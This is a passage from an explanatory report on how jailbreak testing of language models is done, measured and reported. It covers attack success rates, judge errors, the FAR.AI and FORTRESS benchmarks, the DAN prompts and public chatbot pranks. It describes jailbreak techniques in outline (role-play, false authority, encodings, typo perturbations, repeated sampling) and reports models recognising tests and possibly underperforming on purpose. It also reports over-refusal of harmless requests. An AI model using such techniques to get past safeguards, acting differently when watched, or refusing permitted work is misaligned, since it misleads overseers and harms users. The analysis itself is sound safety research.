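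The improvement over the previous design is also less certain than it appears from the table. At the previous design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, testers would have found one or none nearly half the time by luck. The attempts were not really independent, since testers build on what they have already tried, which weakens the comparison further. The evidence of improvement over the oldest system is stronger, but by the same calculation, so few failures would still occur by luck about 12% of the time.

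Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme, which paid outsiders for successful attacks, made 569,000 attempts on the design in the third row without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. A clean result therefore depends on who did the testing, and a large number of attempts doesn't make up for a lack of skill.

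### Repairing and testing again

A report should lead to repairs, followed by a check that they work. Testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found that they could obtain sexual images by asking for innocent objects that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Majumdar and colleagues argue that a developer should record each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix has not caused another. They accept that a developer need not fix everything, but they consider red-teaming "performative" if there is no working process for turning findings into repairs.

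The retest has to include attacks the developer has not seen before. Otherwise it may show only that the developer has learned to block a particular list of prompts. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, a practice known as regression testing, and launched new attacks with its latest automated red-teaming software. It also used internal and external testers.

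In its account of the preparations for Astra's release, OpenAI reports that, by its own measure, the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers still got something other than a refusal about one time in twelve. OpenAI also made Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and expanded its monitoring of those users. The same prompt may now get different treatment depending on who sends it, so a tester with a clean new account sees only one version of the safeguards.

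Outside experts can find serious weaknesses even in a model from a company with an established testing programme. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted on its own. After such a result, a developer needs to let the same people attack the repaired version, since they know best how to adapt their technique.

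### Who decides on release?

All six exercises in the 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues uncovered problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The repairs may have been good enough each time, or the companies may never have seriously considered holding a model back. The published accounts rarely gave enough detail about the repairs for an outsider to tell.

By 2026 some companies had begun to restrict releases. The *AI Safety Index* says that models had crossed thresholds their developers judged too consequential for release without strong restrictions, and cites Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic restricted Mythos mainly because of what it could do, rather than because of any particular jailbreak. It later offered the public Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards.

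The testers have no vote in the release decision. At OpenAI, executives can override the internal group that advises on safety, and the Future of Life Institute urges the company to remove that power. The institute also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. A release decision may also come too late to address some risks. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after staff were using the model widely, so those tests could not have informed the decision to let staff use it.

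### Is it "security theater"?

Feffer and colleagues borrowed this phrase from critics of security measures that reassure people without protecting them, but their 2024 complaint was narrower. They thought red-teaming could be valuable, and noted that all six exercises had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They objected to companies and regulators treating it as an answer to every risk when nobody had agreed what a test should cover or what its organisers should report. Only half of the exercises had led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and no organiser had disclosed the full cost. The researchers proposed questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a test, such as what level of risk is acceptable and who is responsible for repairs.

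Companies can reasonably keep some details of a red-team test secret, because a full report could show attackers what to do. But that doesn't justify withholding the number of testers, the time they had, the model version they tested or the harms they didn't examine. Readers need this information to judge the result, and it wouldn't help an attacker much.

Majumdar and colleagues make a different criticism, that developers concentrate on the model and neglect everything around it, including the software that connects it to other systems, the people who use it and the organisation that built it. A model may refuse every harmful request in a chat window and still do damage once someone connects it to a company's email. They want red teams to examine seven stages of a system's life, from first idea to retirement.

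Microsoft's work on Bing Chat supports their case and shows that at least one company understood it early. More than 20 Microsoft specialists first explored GPT-4 without the company's own safeguards. After Microsoft built the model into its search engine, more than 50 specialists tested the product in weekly rounds and found risks that were not on the list from the first exercise. The full seven-stage proposal is difficult to apply because it is so broad. A test that covers staff incentives and business plans as well as prompts may be good management, but it is hard to finish before a release date and harder to score. Testing both the model and the finished product, as Microsoft did, addresses the most pressing part of the objection.

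Reporting has improved since 2024, but mainly at the largest companies. The *AI Safety Index*, which used evidence available up to 3 June 2026, looked at nine developers. Four had disclosed outside testing of their leading model before release:

| Model | Outside organisations named | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1 | Testers may publish after the company's review, possibly with cuts |
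| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 5 | Pre-release results need OpenAI's approval |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 3 | The company publishes its own summary |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 | Not stated |

The number of organisations is a poor guide to the quality of the testing, since one organisation with deep access may find more than several contractors with little. Of the other five developers, Z.ai said it had commissioned no such tests, and the institute found no account of any from xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Some of the evidence comes from the companies' own survey answers, which the institute could not always check.

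OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay outside testers, and both say that payment never depends on the findings. Some of OpenAI's testers decline the money. Payment is a smaller problem than control over publication, because a tester who finds something alarming may be unable to say so until the model is on sale. The institute also looked for outside reviews of the methods and conclusions of the companies' own tests for dangerous capabilities, and found none at any of the nine companies.

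## How are the results measured, and what does a clean result show?

Testers usually summarise a round of adversarial prompting by its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the model gives the prohibited output. These two measures can differ widely. If a tester tries 100 wordings of each of ten requests and gets one harmful answer to each request, the rate is 1% of attempts but 100% of requests. To interpret an attack success rate, readers therefore need to know how many tries the attacker had, which requests the tester chose, and who or what judged the answers.

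### The number of tries

Suppose that each try at a request has the same chance, p, of drawing a harmful answer, and that the tries are independent. The chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. If p is 0.1%, an attacker who uses a script to make 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, even though each try has a 99.9% chance of failing.

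To predict what a persistent attacker will achieve, a tester has to try each request many times and record the results separately, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose that half the requests never work and the other half work 0.2% of the time. The average value of p is still 0.1%, so a test with one try per request would give the same result as if all the requests were equally hard. But after 1,000 tries at each request, the attacker would have succeeded on 86% of the breakable half and none of the rest, or 43% overall. After 10,000 tries, the overall figure would be only 50%, compared with almost 100% if all the requests were equally hard.

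Researchers sometimes compare success rates that come from very different numbers of tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. One attack scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 tries at each request (eight answers under each of 49 settings), while the second had one. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The comparison therefore gives no good reason to think the first attack is better.

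Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition could achieve without a jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to a small version of Llama 2, 50 times each, with the model set to vary its answers widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model. The judges differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repetition may explain much of the success of some elaborate attacks.

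Another experiment varied the randomness of the model's answers. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the rate over 49 tries rose considerably as randomness increased. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, which made those much more likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

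### The choice of requests

Developers protect some subjects much more heavily than others. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. A developer can truthfully report strong resistance in biology while users post the model's abusive language online. An average over both subjects would mostly reflect how many requests of each kind the tester included.

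Some request sets also contain questions that no model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large study of jailbreaks and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The study had reported that attacks got past OpenAI's ban on political activities more than 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts behind that figure and judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two would not, and the other seven were borderline. Without any attack, the models in the study answered between 31% and 52% of the full set. The most likely explanation for such high rates may be that the requests are not very harmful.

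### The judge

Even with a good set of requests, researchers have to decide which answers count as successes. They usually use a program as the judge, and it misses some real successes and counts some failures as successes. If the true success rate is a, and the judge correctly counts a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, the reported rate will on average be ta + f(1 − a).

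If a judge's error rates differ between models, two equally safe models can look different. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on both. If the judge recognises 90% of the successes on the first model and counts 30% of the failures as successes, it will report a 60% success rate. If those rates are 76% and 16% on the second model, it will report 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing a judge's error rates separately for each model and each jailbreaking method.

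*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters. It first reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging program.

The researchers then gave eight judges from those papers the same set of answers. They had put 520 requests to Llama 2 and Llama 3, using two automated attacks on each. One of the researchers read all 1,040 answers from the weaker attack and counted successes on 4.2% of requests for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, too small a difference to show that either model was safer. On the same answers, the eight judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

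Two of the judges disagreed about which model was weaker:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reader | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes that the human reader had found on Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool counted 34 Llama 3 answers as successes that the human had not, nearly all of them refusals. The tool processes the answer without the request, and it apparently flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

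The scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of judge. One judge graded answers from 1 to 5. When the researchers counted every score of 3 or more as a success, the success rate was 4.6%, but when they counted only a 5, it was 1.3%. Judges sometimes disagreed about what counts as harm. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand their victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as a parody.

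These results come from old models and one human reader, whose judgments Wan and colleagues present as a reference point rather than the truth. Still, all eight judges rated the second attack at least 58 percentage points above the first. A difference that large is safe to believe, but a gap of two or three points between models could easily come from the choice of judge.

### Harmless requests that the model refuses

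A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Testers therefore also need to measure the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the data company Scale AI that measures both. Specialists wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and paired each with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. In one pair, the adversarial prompt is a request for a retelling of a 1950 robbery in Boston in which the thieves defeat modern security systems, and the harmless prompt is a request for only an account of the robbery.

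For each adversarial prompt, the specialists also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer would help a criminal. Three language models answer these questions, and the majority decides. The risk score is the average percentage of "yes" verdicts, so a partly useful answer counts for something. A fourth model checks how many of the harmless prompts the tested model refuses. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds a private set of prompts, includes these results for models from 2024 and 2025:

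| Model | Risk score (0 to 100) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | 61.68 | 1.58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of these models, but it refused about one harmless prompt in five, so a historian or a chemistry teacher might prefer almost any other model in the table. But Claude 4 Opus did better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both risk and refusals of harmless prompts, so a developer can sometimes reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

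All three of the benchmark's judges (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) are also on its leaderboard, so each helps grade its own answers. The harmless twins may also be too easy. Most models will recount a famous robbery, but a working virologist asks questions much closer to the forbidden ones, and a model that rarely refuses the first kind of prompt may refuse the second more often.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports both kinds of error for biology requests, based on the model's own refusals without the classifiers. GPT-5.4 refused about 30% of the harmless requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1%. Over the same period, the share of unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests rose from 3.9% to 5.7%. OpenAI also says that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models. It acknowledges that this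 can obstruct harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. The increase in blocking is an improvement only if most of the blocked activity is harmful.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI's July 2026 test, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), avoids several of these problems by using the same attacks and requests on models from four companies. The researchers assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are openly malicious, and half are technical requests for information that is itself dangerous. Two specialists reviewed each technical request. The researchers tried to exclude requests that an attacker could make ordinary by leaving out the motive, such as a question about getting a gun to shoot into a crowd.

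To check that the models would normally refuse the requests, the researchers first sent each of the 360 ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. The high success rates that followed therefore came from the attacks.

The attacks used 67 building blocks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encodings. The researchers took most of the ideas from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote them because companies tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks. Software combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer used the same blocks to design 500 more, choosing combinations that tend to work.

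Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so each attack had to pass three stages in a domain. It first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 others. The survivors faced all 72 requests in the domain, and the researchers called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. An attack had to be universal in only one of the five domains to enter the totals:

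| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. On the weak models, the expert's attacks were universal far more often than the random ones. The share rose from about 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from about 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, so experience seems to have helped mainly in exploiting weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

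The costs of $58 and $278 are the money spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also calculated what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak in a given domain, if the attacker ran a cheap test on each candidate before confirming it on about 100 requests. Excluding biology, that cost is between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the cheap test would pay several times more. These figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the prices.

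The technical report records no universal jailbreaks in biology, even for the weak models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For universal jailbreaks, it therefore does not support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. Both models' developers appear to filter biology requests before they reach the model. Gemini's service blocked nearly all the plain biology requests at this stage and none of the cyber ones.

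The automated judge's errors may explain part of the biology result. The judge counted an answer as a success only if it passed three checks, for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. On 600 answers that humans had also labelled, it wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes, and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The misses can't be that uniform, because the same procedure found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. But some attacks that scored just under 75% may really have reached the threshold.

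Nobody knows how many successful attacks the judge misses on the strong models. The human check covered 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review none was a real jailbreak. This is good evidence that the attacks rarely worked, but it left the researchers with no successes on which to test the judge. Missed successes are unlikely to change the ranking, since even a poor judge would probably have detected hundreds of universal jailbreaks.

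FAR.AI did not test harmless requests, so its results don't show how much usefulness the strong models lost in exchange for their clean results. Claude Fable 5's service blocked every plain harmful request before the model began to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked most of the biology and cyber requests but few of the others, so the model itself usually had to refuse those. Fable 5's approach may be safer, or it may be one reason the model also blocks so much routine work. The leaderboard can't show which.

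### What "none found" shows

When a random search finds no universal attack, the number of tries limits how common such attacks are likely to be. If a share r of all possible attacks were universal, 1,000 random draws would miss every one of them with probability (1 − r)<sup>1,000</sup>, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence after n random tries without a success. FAR.AI found no universal attack in 1,000 random tries against GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks in its collection are universal against that model.

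This result is weaker than it may seem, because the building blocks can form more than 100 million different attacks, and under a 0.3% limit 300,000 or more of them could still be universal. The limit also covers only attacks made from these building blocks that the screening and the judge would have recognised as universal. The rule does not apply to the expert's 500 attacks, because they were not random draws, but they are still useful evidence because so many of them worked on the other models.

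The $14,000 figure comes from the same rule. It estimates the least an attacker would need to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists, by choosing attacks at random with FAR.AI's software. In the breakdown by domain, the figure is $14,200 wherever the search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5. It therefore reflects how far FAR.AI searched and can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol.

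Other testers did break GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks of the model's cyber safeguards in every round of testing before its launch on 9 July 2026, often within hours. Some worked in long tasks where the model searched for software flaws and developed ways to exploit them, and these jailbreaks did not appear to make the model less capable. GPT-5.5 had done little better in April. OpenAI reports in its system card that the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours.

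FAR.AI tested both models after their release and found nothing. The results can all be correct because the tests differed. The institute's testers of GPT-5.6 Sol could see the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and, in real time, the classifiers' verdicts. OpenAI points out that real attackers have none of this. OpenAI had also tried to block the reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol by launch, and FAR.AI began testing it a few days after launch.

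FAR.AI also used only fixed attacks, prepared in advance. Adaptive attacks generally do better against well-defended models, but Timm and colleagues left them out because of their cost and call their standard a minimum for that reason. The test is useful for identifying models that are vulnerable to cheap, widely known techniques, though a model that passes may still be vulnerable to a skilled person with a few hours to spend.

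OpenAI's own search shows that a result of zero can apply to only one attack. The company used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It measured success by how many hacking tasks an attacker could complete with all the safeguards running, which is closer to real harm than counting answers. The best jailbreak it found had a success rate of 10% at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. Despite the 0% result, the institute still expects further testing to find jailbreaks similar to the ones it reported.

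A clean result is therefore best read as showing that a particular search found no successful attack. People searched seriously for weaknesses in Anthropic's newer classifiers, spending 1,700 hours on attacks, while FAR.AI searched broadly with 1,500 mostly automated attacks. These efforts give good reason to think that a casual attacker would fail, but little reason to think that the institute's experts would fail too.

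### The tested system and the released one

These results assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. Models sometimes notice that they are being tested, and a model that noticed might refuse a request it would otherwise answer. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI notes that the lower figure might mean that the model notices tests less often, or only that it mentions them less often.

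In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 had a reason to do badly on purpose. OpenAI reports that the model showed signs of recognising the test in 52% of the samples with that reason and in none of the samples without it. These tests looked for deception and sabotage, so they don't show how often a model recognises a jailbreak attempt as a test or how it then behaves. But a harmful request placed in a strange role-play must often look like a test, and testers can't reliably rule out that the model sees it as one.

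The system may also change between the test and the release. After the UK institute got past GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration fault, so the institute could not confirm that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that other outside testers had found and OpenAI had verified. That is reassuring about those jailbreaks, but it does not replace the check the institute could not complete.

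A tested model can also have weaker safeguards than the public version. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI deliberately weakened the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model for the July test in which the two models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The public versions have stronger safeguards against such attacks, so the incident is weak evidence of how they would behave.

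Axios reports that independent evaluators used to have about five weeks to test a model before its launch and now sometimes have only five days. That may be enough to run a large set of known attacks, but it leaves little time to examine changes the developer makes just before release.

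## Who jailbreaks models after release, and why?

An outside tester may have five days with a model before its launch, but the public can attack it for as long as it stays available. Some people jailbreak models out of curiosity or boredom. Others want an audience, a job, or writing that the model normally refuses to produce. Independent safety researchers look for weaknesses in the model, while criminals and armed groups want its help. Nobody knows how large each group is. Researchers can interview willing jailbreakers and collect publicly posted prompts, but both methods miss people who keep their jailbreaks private.

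### Curiosity, play and reputation

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports the interviews that NVIDIA later summarised. The researchers spoke to 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. They started with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The group included professors, students, security testers, an artist, a game designer and a cannabis farm's inventory manager. The researchers asked them to demonstrate an attack on screen, then sorted nearly 27 hours of recordings by theme.

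Most interviewees attacked models in their own time, for fun or out of curiosity. One described getting absorbed for an hour or two in a question they hadn't meant to explore. Some treated it as a game in which they tried to get things such as a drug recipe, instructions for raising the dead or a plan to turn the world into paper clips. One of them set these challenges for friends and family.

Reputation also motivated some interviewees. One person's comic ChatGPT rewrite of a pop song reached about 100,000 people on Twitter, and another hoped to be hired to attack models. A few already did this for a living, and a professional team had copied its early methods from Twitter users.

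Many were also worried about what AI might do. One was protesting OpenAI's assurances rather than its restrictions, and wanted to show the public that the company's head, Sam Altman, did not have his systems under control. The same person did not much care whether a chatbot said racist things.

The amateurs worked in a far less orderly way than authorised testers do. Most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, relied on intuition and kept poor records, though several thought they should keep better ones. They borrowed ideas from each other in group chats and on social media. A prompt that worked one day might fail the next, because developers kept changing the models.

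The interviewees said they had no wish to harm anyone or break the law. Their answers are weak evidence about jailbreakers in general, because Inie and colleagues recruited people who shared their work openly and included a lack of malice in their definition of the activity. The researchers also acknowledged that interviewees were unlikely to confess a crime to them.

### "Do Anything Now"

Posted prompts provide evidence about a much larger group. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. The researchers used the labels that users had attached to their posts, then checked the prompts by hand, and counted 1,405 as jailbreaks.

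The study takes its name from the best-known family of these prompts, usually called DAN. A DAN prompt tells ChatGPT to play a character who can ignore OpenAI's rules, and some versions add a game in which the character loses points for refusing. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) calls DAN a universal jailbreak because people could attach the same text to almost any forbidden question. The collection's earliest copy of the basic version dates from 8 January 2023. Variants appeared on other forums and Discord about a month later, and the basic version stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI had learned to block it.

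Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept producing them for more than 100 days, and the most active shared 36 over 250 days, moving on to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models appeared.

The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording into 131 families. Nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and these small families circulated for an average of 42 days. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days on average, and one of the most effective prompts stayed online for more than 240 days. These figures measure how long prompts circulated, which may be longer than they worked.

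To measure how well the jailbreaks worked, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 large families and combined them with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted. They tried each combination five times on six models. On GPT-4, the average success rate was 68.5%, and the best jailbreak reached 99.9%. For GPT-3.5, they also compared three versions released during 2023:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered without a jailbreak | Average with a jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
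|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The model answered two-fifths of the questions without a jailbreak because many of them, such as requests for legal advice or campaign material, were not very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same fault in another study's questions. The questions about illegal activity are a better test. The March version answered 5.3% of those without a jailbreak, 51.7% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

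By November, adding a well-known jailbreak made GPT-3.5 much less likely to answer. It even refused to add one and one when some of the old jailbreaks were attached, so the researchers inferred that OpenAI had installed a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves. Putting typing errors into 10% of the words was enough to raise the best success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Three jailbreaks from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes. OpenAI had apparently blocked the most widely shared prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

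The prompts also provide some evidence of what people wanted. One family demanded swearing in every sentence. When the researchers used a prompt from another family to ask ChatGPT for campaign emails, it declined because its "sole purpose" was "satisfying men's desires". Some users clearly wanted sexual or abusive writing. Protest is harder to establish as a motive. DAN prompts describe an AI that has broken free of its limits, but the writers addressed those words to the model and may have chosen them only because they worked.

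Even a large collection can miss the jailbreaks that people value most. To avoid detection, some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts publicly. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

### What later studies add

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, repeated the exercise with newer models. Their software searched Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X for discussions of ways to attack language models, and a language model judged which posts were relevant. The researchers tested 198 attacks from January to May 2025 on nine commercial models. Psychological approaches such as role-play and storytelling worked much better than technical tricks such as encoding.

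An attack that worked on one model often failed on another, whereas the best jailbreaks of 2023 had worked on models from several developers. Perhaps developers' defences had become less alike. Gasmi and colleagues' sample contains only what people chose to post, so it can't support their claim that psychological manipulation is the "dominant threat vector".

Conversation logs are useful because they include failed jailbreaks. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) combined 2.2 million conversations from public collections, including two collections from hacking events at DEF CON. They classed about 5% of the conversations as jailbreak attempts and about a third of those attempts as successes. The attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations on measures such as vocabulary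 and readability. The researchers concluded that the sophistication of ordinary users' jailbreaks has a practical limit, and that developers are not facing an endless arms race.

That conclusion depends on an unusual definition of jailbreaking. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempt if software rated the user's words as toxic, and as a success if it rated the chatbot's words as toxic too. Under this definition, a polite request for help with a weapon would not count as an attempt, but an annoyed customer swearing at the chatbot would count as a failed one if it replied civilly. In the one collection that covered a long period, the chatbot's toxicity fell in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to an update. But the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked almost as well on the June version of GPT-3.5 as on the March one. The toxicity ratings therefore seem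 to measure abusive conversation more than jailbreaking.

There is better evidence that jailbreaking needs little expertise. In an experiment reported in *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 92 people from varied backgrounds tried to write jailbreaks. According to Inie and colleagues' summary, people without technical training could write effective ones, although those who claimed to know more about jailbreaking tended to succeed more often. The models tested are now old, and the best current ones are much harder for a beginner to break.

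### Pranks and real harm

The most famous public attacks have been jokes at a company's expense. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay, which Perez and colleagues cited as a warning, on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day. Some users had got it to post racist messages by telling it to repeat their words. Tay was much cruder than today's language models, but it showed that hostile users may arrive within hours of a launch, and that whatever they get a chatbot to post in public appears under the company's name.

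In December 2023, a visitor to a California car dealer's website told the sales chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT, to agree with everything a customer said. It then agreed to sell him a new Chevrolet for one dollar. The dealer did not sell him the car. The prank showed how little separates a business's instructions from a customer's when both reach the model as text. The dealer was embarrassed but lost no money, because the chatbot could not complete a sale. A chatbot able to issue refunds or change prices could have cost it money.

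The following month, a customer of the delivery company DPD couldn't get its chatbot to help him find a parcel. He persuaded it to swear and to write a poem about how useless the company was. He did this partly for amusement and partly out of annoyance at the service. DPD blamed a recent update and switched off the AI part of the service. A chatbot that behaved well may therefore need testing again after an update.

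One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees distinguished embarrassment from harm. If you trick a private chatbot into being rude and only you see the reply, "who cares, right?" It becomes a problem when the output reaches other people, as it did with Tay. The interviewee had also seen an attack that made a website that wrote illustrated children's stories produce pictures of beheadings.

Microsoft judges a jailbreak by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the technique, according to Kumari in *Explained*. The same role-play prompt might get a joke from a delivery company's chatbot and useful instructions from a model with extensive weapons knowledge. A harmless-looking prank can therefore reveal a dangerous technique, but on its own it doesn't show that the technique works on dangerous requests, which developers usually guard against more heavily.

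### The race to break each new model

People were already exposing failures within hours of a major release when Inie and colleagues conducted their interviews. The best-known person doing this today is Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who posts attacks on new models, often on the day of release, and keeps a public collection of them. Pliny's targets have included Claude Fable 5. Pliny has described the work both as liberating the AI and as a personal victory over the companies' researchers, a mix of protest and competition.

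Claims of a quick jailbreak are easy to believe for some models. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 with so little effort that a skilled amateur could probably do the same in an evening. For a well-defended model, a screenshot is much weaker evidence, because it shows one answer but not how many attempts came before it or whether the answer is accurate.

People also post their successes and rarely their failures. If 5,000 people each try a prompt that works once in a thousand attempts, about five will have a screenshot to post. Someone who saw only those screenshots might think the model had no working safeguards.

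Other people could settle many of these claims by reproducing the jailbreak, but they would need the full prompt, which the finder may withhold for good or bad reasons. In 2023, the website JailbreakChat offered a rough substitute. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), its users voted on whether each prompt worked and could change their votes later, so a prompt's score could fall after a developer blocked it. Votes are still a poor test, because the voters may have tried different requests and defined success differently.

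Some of the people who publish jailbreaks are safety researchers who would rather report them privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that when reporting channels don't work, some finders publish to gain attention, to retaliate or to force a quick repair. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. In a case like this, a researcher may have no other way to put pressure on the developer, but publishing a working prompt also makes it available to criminals.

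### Criminals and armed groups

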